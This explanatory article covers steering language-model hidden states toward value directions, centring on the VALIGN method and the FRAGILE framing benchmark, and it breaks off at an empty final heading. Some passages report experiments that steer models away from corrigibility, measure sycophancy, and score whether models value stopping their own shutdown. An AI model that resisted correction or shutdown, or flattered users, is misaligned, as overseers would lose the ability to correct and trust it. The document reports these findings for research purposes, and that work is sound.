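# Steering a language model's hidden states toward a stable value direction

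## Hidden states, value directions and steering

Value steering changes a large language model's choices by intervening while the model runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of steps, and uses the result to choose its next word. Researchers steer the model by editing the lists partway through, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers that they take to represent a value such as security or benevolence. This leaves the model's weights, the parameters set during training, unchanged. Researchers hope the model will then answer similar questions in a similar way, even when the wording or setting differs.

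Writing instructions into the prompt and training the model further are the two familiar ways to get the same result. Steering needs no further training, and an operator can switch it on or off for each request. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on the wider family of methods in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They found that the methods all identify how the model represents a concept, then use that knowledge to control the output. They also found that the methods still work poorly with several concepts at once, long texts, and inputs unlike those used to find the direction.

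### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer in a stack then updates every token's vector, using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Papers also call hidden states "activations" or "representations", and many use "residual stream" for the running vector that the layers update.

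Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every text, but after a few layers it differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans, because the layers have mixed in information from the preceding words. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An edit at layer 13 therefore affects the output only through the remaining 19 layers, which can amplify it, change its direction or cancel it.

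### Concepts as directions

Adding numbers to a hidden state can only have a sensible effect if the hidden state represents concepts in a fairly simple way. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that moving along that direction makes the concept more present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the idea's appeal to a 2013 finding that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so a single gender vector roughly converts one member of each pair into the other.

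*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version. If a text brings in concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept has its own vector cᵢ, then the hidden state is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

On this picture, steering toward security means adding some more of the security vector to the sum.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their concepts as directions, is false, because researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Steering needs only the weak version, that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. That seems right for values in particular, since a benevolence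 direction at layer 13 of one Llama model is no evidence about a security direction in Qwen.

Their survey also shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello moves, then tried to read the board from its hidden states with a linear classifier. The classifier was right only 62–75% of the time when it had to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99% of the time when it had to tell "my" pieces from "yours". The information was in the hidden states all along, encoded under a different concept. A model's own concepts may likewise not match what psychologists mean by "security".

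A classifier of this kind, called a probe, shows that a concept can be read from the hidden states, but not that later layers use it. A steering experiment tests this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match. Such experiments tend to work best in the middle layers. In one study of six behaviours in a 28-layer model, cited by Lee and colleagues, steering and probing both worked best at layer 15. The mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, and researchers have not yet explained why the middle layers work better.

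A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model represents the extra concepts as directions that are not quite perpendicular. Pushing the state along one direction then also moves it a little along others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can shift from layer to layer and from language to language.

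### The basic recipe

Most value steering starts from contrastive pairs, which are pairs of texts meant to differ only in whether they express the value. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts the averages:

d = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is the mean-difference direction. To steer, the researcher runs the model on a new input and replaces the hidden state h at that layer:

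h → h + αd

The number α is the steering strength (some papers write ε for theirs). A negative α pushes away from the value.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) turned this into the standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question about a behaviour, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. One text ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers took the hidden states at that letter. They tried every layer and found that the effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. At run time, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

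Steering had large effects on most of the seven behaviours. In the 13B model, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from developers) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. The exception was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering hardly changed scores on a general-knowledge test, but larger multipliers worsened free-form text, so Panickssery and colleagues kept α small.

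A toy example with two-dimensional hidden states shows how the recipe works and how it goes wrong. Suppose the positive texts produce the states (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the negative texts produce (1, 1) and (1, 3).

- The positive average is (3, 1) and the negative average is (1, 2).
- Their difference is d = (2, −1).
- With α = 0.5, a new state (0, 2) becomes (0, 2) + (1, −0.5) = (1, 1.5).

Suppose the first number encodes the value and the second encodes the topic, such as how much a text is about money. The push raised the value from 0 to 1, as intended, but it also lowered the topic from 2 to 1.5. The error comes from the second pair, (4, 1) against (1, 3), whose negative text was more about money than its positive one. The first pair matched on topic, so it added no error. Averaging over more pairs would remove the error only if the mismatches ran in both directions and cancelled. If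 negative examples tend to be more about money than positive ones, d will stay tilted even with a thousand pairs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real models, where whatever co-occurs with the concept in the dataset can leak into the direction.

### History

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces steering back to 2019, when Subramani and his colleagues used optimisation to find a vector that made a frozen LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers, reproduce a chosen sentence. In 2022 they moved to GPT-2, a transformer, and coined the term "steering vector". They subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones. Applied at strength 1.0, the difference left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". In 2023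 Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, used the difference between hidden states on a single pair of prompts, which was quick but did not work consistently across behaviours. The same year, Zou and colleagues extended the approach to concepts such as honesty, under the name representation engineering. CAA, which used hundreds of pairs instead of one, appeared online in December 2023 and at ACL, a major language-processing conference, in 2024.

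### Comparing directions and removing them

Two tools recur in nearly every experiment. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when a and b point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy case, the cosine between d = (2, −1) and the pure value direction (1, 0) is about 0.89. Although this is close to 1, d still moves the topic half as much as it moves the value.

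Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two value directions therefore indicates a strong relation, and a cosine near 0 is what we would expect by chance. Lee and colleagues use this point to criticise earlier work that treated near-perpendicular concept vectors as a discovery about how models organise concepts.

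Projecting out removes the component of a vector along a given direction. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, then

h → h − (h · u) u

Projecting the topic direction (0, 1) out of d = (2, −1) leaves (2, 0). Steering with this cleaned vector moves (0, 2) to (1, 2), which leaves the topic component unchanged. In a real model, researchers have to estimate the topic direction from another set of texts, which may have flaws of their own.

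Researchers also project a direction out of hidden states to erase a concept instead of steering against it. Projecting d out of (0, 2) gives (0.8, 1.6), which has no component along d. A neutral text's hidden state, however, may have a nonzero component along d.

### What counts as a value

For lists of values, this research relies heavily on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and guide people's lives. "Trans-situational" matters for steering because it separates a value from an attitude toward one particular thing. Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. The table lists them in that order, so the values in the first and last rows are also neighbours.

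| Value | What it aims at | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
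| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking personal success fits with seeking status and gets in the way of helping others, so achievement sits beside power and across from benevolence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they rank highest, but the pattern of conflicts stays much the same. If directions inside a model follow the circle, steering toward achievement should also raise power and lower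 benevolence. This needs to be tested separately in models, because the evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires filled in by people.

The ten categories are also less fixed than they look in a table. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which can be divided into more or fewer named parts, and divides the circle into 19 values. Security, for example, is split into personal and societal security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, but concern for personal security did not. A "security direction" derived from texts about locking the front door may therefore differ from one derived from texts about public order.

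In machine learning, "value" also has an unrelated meaning, the reward or success that a system can expect from its current state. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for value in this sense in Qwen3-8B. They built conversations in which the model had to guess a hidden rule, and subtracted its average hidden state before it satisfied the rule from the average afterwards. Steering the model up the resulting direction made it continue with a mathematics problem, and steering it down made it backtrack more. The arithmetic is the same as in CAA, but the direction tracks confidence, not values such as benevolence or tradition. Jiang and colleagues also scale their vector to length 1 and report strength as a percentage of the average length of a hidden state, whereas CAA multiplies the raw difference by α. Strengths from the two papers therefore can't be compared without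 a conversion.

### Why stability is in question

Steering a model toward a stable value direction is useful mainly if its priorities change from one context to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on choices between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and stopping the model's own shutdown. They posed each choice as a bare question, and again as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script.

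The broad order of outcomes was nearly the same across settings, with rank correlations averaging 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The finer trade-offs changed considerably. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate (how much of one is worth a given amount of the other) was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. In the school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none of the regions for the bare question, the news article or the Reddit post.

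Random noise does not explain this. In a companion test on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant shifts in 37% of comparisons between settings for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the question and 5% when they changed the randomness of the model's sampling.

People can pursue competing values at different times but not in a single act, so a forced choice shows which one they prioritize (Schwartz, 2022). *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard Schwartz questionnaire with their choices in concrete dilemmas that pitted opposing values against each other. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower priority. Assigned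 roles also had a strong effect. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value more when arguing for a side than when neutral, and less when arguing against it.

Other results suggest that models' values are fairly stable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that decisions between values stayed highly stable when five language models reworded the prompts, although self-reported values shifted somewhat. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), changes to the prompt mostly altered how strongly a model expressed a value and seldom whether the model was for or against it. Tradition was among the steadier values in that study, while benevolence and security, two popular targets for steering, were among the more variable.

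These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rewording a question had little effect in Trhlik's experiments either, but changing the task around it did matter. A model can also favour benevolence in every setting while the weight it gives benevolence doubles from one setting to another. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 106 models, whose answers vary from one query to the next but stay around a fixed centre. The evidence for the variation is weaker than the evidence for the fixed centre, because it comes from repeatedly asking models which emoji belongs to a tweet, a subjective question that has little to do with values.

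Some of this movement is harmless. A model asked to argue as a civil-rights activist should sound like one. The reason to steer is that a model's choices can also change when nothing relevant has, such as when the same options are framed differently. The natural measure of this is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the presentation does.

A consistency score can be misleadingly high when most of the cases are of one kind, as Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *VALCON*. They asked 24 models to write short cases that either complied with a stated principle or violated it. Each model then judged its own cases without being shown which kind it had meant to write. The consistency score was the share of verdicts that matched the model's original intention. Qwen3-14B scored 93.49%, but only 9.23% of its cases were violations. When Wu and colleagues gave the two kinds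 of case equal weight, its score fell to 67.55%. Together, the two scores imply that its verdicts matched its intentions on about 99% of the compliant cases but only about 36% of the violating ones.

Even that low figure reflects more than unstable values. Wu and colleagues examined 200 disagreements from across the benchmark and attributed 82% to the writing stage, where the model had failed to produce the kind of case it was asked for. Only 15% were reversals by the model as judge. A low flip rate can also mislead anyone steering for stability. A push strong enough to make a model choose the cautious option every time would reduce its flip rate to zero, but its choices would no longer depend on the case.

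## Keeping a decision steady when only the wording changes: VALIGN

A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by how the options are described, when the facts are the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard example in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of people saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. Only 22% chose the same programme when the descriptions gave the number of deaths, which for that programme was 400.

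Language models show framing effects too. VALIGN, a method from 2026, tries to suppress them by pushing a model's hidden states toward the model's stated values and removing traces of the framing. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the flip rate, which measures how often rewording changes the model's decision, from 28.6% to 13.2%. It had a smaller effect on two other models, and the value direction accounts for only part of the improvement.

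### The FRAGILE benchmark

VALIGN's developers also built the benchmark they tested it on, *FRAGILE*. It contains 24,070 scenarios, which they adapted from existing collections of moral dilemmas, medical triage problems, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each scenario offers two options, and the model has to reply with a single label. The researchers sample ten replies and take the majority label as the decision.

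There are three kinds of framing. In value-tinted narration, a language model finds a perspective from which one option looks reasonable and links that perspective to one of Schwartz's ten values. A model then rewrites the scenario so that its emphasis reflects this value, without naming the value or adding facts. The temporal slice adds short-term wording ("right now", "this week") to the option the tested model rejected and long-term wording to the one it chose. This framing always works against the model's first choice, so its flip rate is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Narrative vividness rewrites one option as an action scene and the other in the flat prose of a policy document.

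One of the moral dilemmas concerns sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster that might end human civilisation. In the original text, the information is certain and the sacrifice would stop the disaster. In the version with a security framing, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it" and "the singular, guaranteed path" to survival. This rewrite received full marks for preserving the facts, but it adds the claim that nothing else would work. A model that changes its answer because of that claim has a good reason to do so.

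A language model screened all the rewrites, and three human annotators checked a sample of its work. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.75 or higher on how noticeable, how pure and how natural the framing was. The correlation was only 0.62 on whether the rewrite kept the facts, which is the criterion that matters most for this benchmark.

In three small open models from 2024, value-tinted narration flipped the most decisions: 39.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, 36.3% in Mistral 7B and 47.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. Temporal framing flipped 30.2%, 23.0% and 37.9%, and vividness flipped 17.4%, 8.6% and 14.0%. The order was the same in two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with average flip rates of 35.6%, 25.2% and 11.6%.

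### How many of the flips come from framing

A model that changes its answer under a value-tinted rewrite might have changed it under any rewrite. To check, the researchers translated the scenarios into another language and back, which changes the words but keeps the emphasis, and counted how many decisions flipped. The flip rate was 21.3 percentage points higher with value-tinted narration than with these paraphrases, and 8.6 points higher with the temporal slice. Vividness flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing.

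If value-tinted narration flips about 40% of decisions and the paraphrase control flips about 19%, then any rewording would cause roughly half of the "framing" flips. For temporal framing, the share is more than two-thirds. For vividness, no framing effect remains, and the flips reflect only the model's unsteady answers. *FRAGILE* also reports that flips consistently follow the framing's intended direction. In the temporal case, this is weaker evidence of a framing effect than it seems, because there are only two options and the framing always favours the one the model had rejected, so a flip can hardly go any other way.

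The temporal effect is also very uneven. In three further small models, it flipped between 65% and 78% of decisions on one set of triage problems, but only 4% to 11% on one of the sets of moral dilemmas. The researchers forbade new consequences and allowed only a shift in how near the existing ones seem. But triage means deciding who needs help first, so writing "immediately" into one patient's description and "over time" into another's arguably changes what the decision should depend on.

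*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found almost no framing effect when eight models made high-stakes decisions under explicit rules. Adding emotional framing to the cases had an effect size of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for people in similar experiments. Most of FRAGILE's dilemmas, by contrast, have no rule that settles them, so the two results can both be right. An emotional story may have little influence when a rule already decides the case, and more when the model has to weigh one good against another. If so, value steering would be most useful for open dilemmas, where it is also hardest to tell whether a steady answer is a good one.

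*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) studies the same kind of stability on public controversies. It has 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's controversy sections, and each pair frames opposite sides of a debate. A consistent model should express similar underlying views in response to both prompts. FRAGILE records only a single label, which makes flips easy to count but leaves out the reasons a model would give.

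### Where framing acts in the network

The VALIGN paper used a logit lens to locate the effect. A logit lens converts the hidden state at each layer into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last one. The paper compared cases where the decision flipped with cases where it didn't. The difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in the last few. Temporal framing produced the largest differences, while those from value-tinted narration began earlier, in the middle of the network.

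The VALIGN paper concludes that framing does not change the intermediate representations and takes effect only when the model settles on its output. This conclusion is too strong, because a logit lens detects only information that already resembles an output word. VALIGN removes framing directions at layer 22 of Llama's 32 layers, which has a large effect on later decisions, so information about the framing must be present well before the final layers.

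To choose a layer, the developers ranked the layers on three criteria: how far apart the hidden states of flipped and unflipped cases were (using 400 scenarios kept out of the main tests), how far apart the directions for Schwartz's ten values were, and how well those directions followed Schwartz's circle. They chose the layer with the best combined rank, which was layer 22 in Llama and Mistral and layer 18 in Qwen. The last two criteria concern directions for individual values, even though VALIGN never steers along any of them.

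### VALIGN step by step

VALIGN's first component is a short text, the "value anchor", added to the system prompt of every input. It asks the model to step back from the urgency, vividness or emotional pull of the presentation and "let your core values guide your judgment". This wording nearly names two of the benchmark's three framings, so it warns the model about what the benchmark tests.

The second component is the value direction, ŵ. With the value anchor in place, the researchers ask the model which criteria or values it bases its decisions on, and record the hidden state at the last token. They remove some variation in style with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then scale the result to length 1.

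The third component is a set of framing directions. For each scenario, the researchers subtract the hidden state for the original text from the hidden state for the reframed one:

Δ = h(framed) − h(base)

They do this for high-vividness, low-vividness, short-term and long-term wording, then pool all the differences and apply PCA. The four strongest components, v̂₁ to v̂₄, are the framing directions. Each may mix several framings, and none is computed from value-tinted narration.

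When the model runs on a new scenario, VALIGN edits the hidden state of the last token of the prompt at the chosen layer. It first adds the value direction and then projects out the four framing directions:

h* = h + αŵ

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ

Unlike CAA, VALIGN uses a contrast only for the framing directions and computes ŵ without a negative text. Subtracting a negative text's hidden states would cancel whatever the two texts had in common, such as the chat format, the first-person voice and the fact that the model is answering a question about itself. The PCA step may remove some of this, but what remains may not be mostly about values. The name "value direction" refers to how VALIGN obtains ŵ and is not evidence that ŵ represents values.

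It is also unclear how well a self-report captures the values a model acts on. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the value preferences that five small models expressed in short and long answers. VALIGN makes a similar change of format when it takes ŵ from an open question about values and applies it to one-label decisions. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues used six kinds of prompt to shift the value rankings of eight models, and concluded that the rankings are not stable. VALIGN's developers asked for the self-report under their own value anchor, so a different anchor might have produced a different ŵ.

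### A worked example

A toy example in three dimensions shows how the two edits interact. It uses h = (1, 2, 3), ŵ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 5, with a single framing direction, (0, 1, 0).

- Adding the value push gives (1, 2, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 6, 3).
- Projecting out the framing direction gives (4, 0, 3).

The projection removed the framing component, as intended, but it also removed most of the value push. Measured along ŵ, the hidden state started at 2.2, rose to 7.2 after the push and fell to 2.4 after the projection. Some of that fall comes from projecting the original state. Without any push, the projection would have left (1, 0, 3), which measures 0.6 along ŵ. The push therefore added 1.8 after the projection, instead of the intended 5.

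The example exaggerates the overlap between ŵ and the framing direction by giving them a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a real model, two unrelated directions would be almost perpendicular, so nearly all of the push would remain. But ŵ and the framing directions may well be related, because the researchers extracted ŵ with a prompt that mentions urgency and vividness.

Rearranging the formula brings out another property. If P stands for projecting out the four framing directions, then

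h′ = Ph + αPŵ

The second term adds the same vector to VALIGN's decision state in every scenario, whether it's a triage case, a court case or a family quarrel. This could make the model rely more on its values, if later layers treat the vector as a signal to do so. It could also just push every decision toward the same label, which would lower the flip rate as well.

### Flip rates with and without VALIGN

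The table gives flip rates across all three framings. The second row comes from a separate test in which the developers used only a value instruction in the system prompt.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Value instruction in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise in the hidden state | 35.7% | 36.4% | 36.0% |
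| Instruction to judge objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |

VALIGN lowered the flip rate in all three models, by 15.4 points in Llama, 3.7 in Mistral and 11.2 in Qwen. In Llama, it also cut the share of decisions flipped by temporal framing from 83.6% to 24.2% on triage problems with three patients instead of two.

The developers also report that the flip rate of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 86.1% to 38.2%. The starting figure is hard to believe because it is three times that of the 8B model, and random answers to two-option questions would produce a flip rate of only 50%. Either the framing determines the larger model's answers almost completely, even in the vividness condition where the smaller one barely responds, or the measurement was faulty. The 70B result adds little support until someone explains it.

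The flip rates around 50% for the objectivity instruction also need explaining, since they are about what we'd expect if the second answer were unrelated to the first. The developers say that prompts like this often shift the model's original answers as well as its framed ones. If they compared framed answers under the new prompt with original answers under the old one, they would have counted flips even where the new prompt shifted both answers the same way. They don't make clear which answers they compared, so these prompts are a poor baseline for measuring VALIGN's advantage.

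### The steering baselines

The VALIGN paper also tests two existing steering methods, CAA and K-CAST, and reports that they and the other baselines consistently made framing sensitivity worse. With CAA, for example, the share of Mistral's cases in which neither the decision nor the underlying probabilities changed much fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. But "consistently" is too strong, because one baseline, random noise, lowered Qwen's flip rate under temporal framing from 37.9% to 26.7%. A similar drop under another intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model's decisions have become more firmly grounded in its values.

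The versions of CAA and K-CAST in this test come from *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025). That paper addresses a different problem, models' tendency to accept a logically invalid argument when its conclusion sounds plausible. For CAA, Valentino and colleagues contrasted cases that the model judged correctly with cases where plausibility had misled it. K-CAST refines CAA for models that need steering in different directions on different inputs. It finds the most similar training examples and uses their labels to choose the sign of α.

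The methods work well on that problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, plain CAA reduced the measure of content bias from 5.39 to 0.96 and raised accuracy from 88.85% to 89.90%. Valentino and colleagues searched strengths from −3 to 3, and the best values for plain CAA were all between −1.5 and 1.8. VALIGN's developers ran the K-CAST baseline at a strength of 5, and at 15 for Mistral. If the two teams scaled their vectors the same way, VALIGN's developers applied much stronger steering than K-CAST's designers ever did.

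A method designed to separate logic from plausibility had no particular reason to help with framing. *DeFrame* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in fairness tests, where existing debiasing methods improved the average score but often failed to narrow the gap between framings. A stronger baseline to compare with VALIGN would be a direction built from original and reframed scenarios, with its strength tuned on held-out cases.

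### How much the prompt does

The most useful comparison in the table is between VALIGN and the system prompt alone. The difference is 0.9 points in Qwen, 2.8 in Mistral and 7.6 in Llama. These differences can be credited to the hidden-state edits only if both rows used the same prompt. The developers describe the instruction in the system-prompt row as generic and don't say that it matches the value anchor in VALIGN. A difference between the prompts could account for some of the gap or hide part of it.

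The developers ran a cleaner test on Llama, combining two framings in a single scenario and comparing VALIGN's own system prompt with the full method. With value-tinted narration plus vividness, the flip rate was 28.1% with no intervention, 24.3% with the prompt alone and 15.7% with the full method. With value-tinted narration plus temporal framing, the figures were 30.6%, 26.9% and 12.8%. The prompt accounts for less than a third of the improvement in both cases, so editing the hidden states clearly reduces flips in Llama. The developers report no such comparison for Qwen, and the table's figures for that model are compatible with the prompt producing nearly all of the improvement.

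*FRAGILE* concludes that anchoring values in the prompt "fails to reliably suppress framing effects" and that the remedy must lie deeper than the prompt. But the effect depended heavily on where the instruction was placed. The instruction slightly raised the flip rate in Llama and Mistral when it came before or after the scenario, but it lowered the rate in all three models when it was in the system prompt, though by only 0.9 points in Mistral. An operator who wants steadier decisions from Qwen2.5 7B could get most of VALIGN's benefit by putting one instruction in the system prompt.

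### Taking VALIGN apart

The developers removed each component in turn from the Llama version. The figures are flip rates.

| Version | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Without the value anchor | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| Without ŵ | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Without projection | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |

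Removing the value direction raises the flip rate for value-tinted narration from 12.8% to 28.7%. For the other two framings, removing it lowers the rate only marginally, and the gains come from the prompt and the projection.

Projection has the reverse pattern. It does not reduce flips under value-tinted narration, which is unsurprising because the researchers left that framing out when they computed the framing directions. But without projection, temporal flips reach 45.6%, compared with 30.2% for the untouched model, and vividness flips nearly double. Pushing toward the model's "own values" alone made its decisions considerably less stable on two of the three framings, and adding projection corrected this.

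This may happen because ŵ overlaps with the framing directions, as in the toy example, and the projection removes the harmful part of the push. Alternatively, a constant push may move many cases close to the point where the two options are equally likely, so that small differences in wording decide the outcome. Measuring the cosine similarity between ŵ and the four framing directions would help separate the two explanations.

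For each of the three framings, a version of VALIGN with one part removed does about as well as the full method or slightly better. Only the full version does well on all three, which helps because an operator won't know in advance which framing a user's question contains. These results also mean that VALIGN is better understood as a set of partial fixes than as a demonstration that values stabilise decisions.

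The developers also credit ŵ with reducing shifts in the answer probabilities even where the decision stays the same. Their unsteered figures for these shifts in Llama differ between tables, but the flip rates match, so the flip rates are safer to rely on.

### Testing whether the direction carries a value

VALIGN needs another control, which replaces ŵ with a fixed random direction of the same length. If the random direction reduced flips just as well, the content of the self-report would be irrelevant. Gaussian noise is not a substitute for this control if it differs from one input to the next, because varying noise naturally makes decisions less consistent, while a fixed push may not.

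Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, used a random direction of equal strength in a closely related experiment. They asked six models 220 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. First they forced each model to choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to help with a hypothetical case in which the user leaned one way, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally.

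In three open-weight models, they computed a mean-difference direction from requests that agreed with the model's own side and requests that disagreed. Unlike ŵ, this direction uses negative examples. They then steered each model against its own side while it helped with the hypothetical cases. Qwen3.8-27B's replies moved from +1.29 to −1.76 on a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers favour the model's own side. Ministral 14B's replies also reversed, but Muse Glimmer 30B's did not. Steering along the random direction left the replies unchanged, except for a small shift in Qwen toward its own side. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the steering, not just its strength.

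They wanted to remove the model's own view from its advice, whereas VALIGN is meant to make that view more dominant. But their experiment supports an assumption behind VALIGN, that a model's own position can have a direction that influences what it recommends.

When Pradhan and colleagues asked the models to argue for an assigned side, the same push at the same layers had almost no effect. The direction could still be read from the hidden states, but the output no longer depended on it. A direction that stabilises one-label choices, like the ones in FRAGILE, may likewise have little or no effect when a user asks for an essay or a list of considerations.

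Steering at full strength also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which Pradhan and colleagues excluded. At half strength, they kept 96% of the replies, and these moved in the same direction. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that moderate steering along framing directions reduced the response pattern of interest in several models, especially Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5B, but in some models the pattern partly returned at higher strengths. VALIGN's main tests would miss garbled text because the model answers with only one label.

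### What happened to accuracy

Most of FRAGILE's scenarios have no right answer, but those from two of its sources do. On role conflicts, VALIGN's effect on accuracy varied widely. The table gives accuracy with VALIGN and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from accuracy on the same framed scenarios without it.

| Model | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1% (−7.9) | 50.4% (−14.3) | 54.5% (−4.9) |
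| Mistral 7B | 42.1% (−18.8) | 62.4% (−0.4) | 62.8% (0.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% (+5.6) | 71.4% (+16.5) | 60.2% (+1.2) |

The source of these scenarios may explain the losses. In *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which the demands of two roles compete, such as those of a parent with a sick child and a researcher with a deadline. They varied the urgency of each demand and treated the more urgent one as the right choice. In a check of 300 stories, a majority of their human annotators agreed with the urgency labels 98% of the time.

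The ten models Shin and colleagues tested mostly followed fixed preferences for certain roles. GPT-4.1, for example, strongly favoured occupational roles. The researchers scored each model by its distance from a policy of always choosing the more urgent role, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 50. The models scored between 72 and 86. The measure penalises a firm preference for the wrong role more heavily than guessing, so a model can score worse than 50 without being wrong most of the time.

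If a model already lets its preferences override urgency, asking it to look past "urgency" and pushing it toward its own values could easily make its answers worse in tasks where urgency determines the right one. VALIGN's developers similarly suggest that the injected values can conflict with the goal of the task. This fits the losses in Llama and Mistral, but it doesn't explain why Qwen improved by 16.5 points under temporal framing. Perhaps the projection removed misleading time cues in Qwen and left the real urgency of the situation readable. Nobody has tested this, and the two effects would be hard to separate without running the ablation on each model.

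### Steady decisions or a fixed answer

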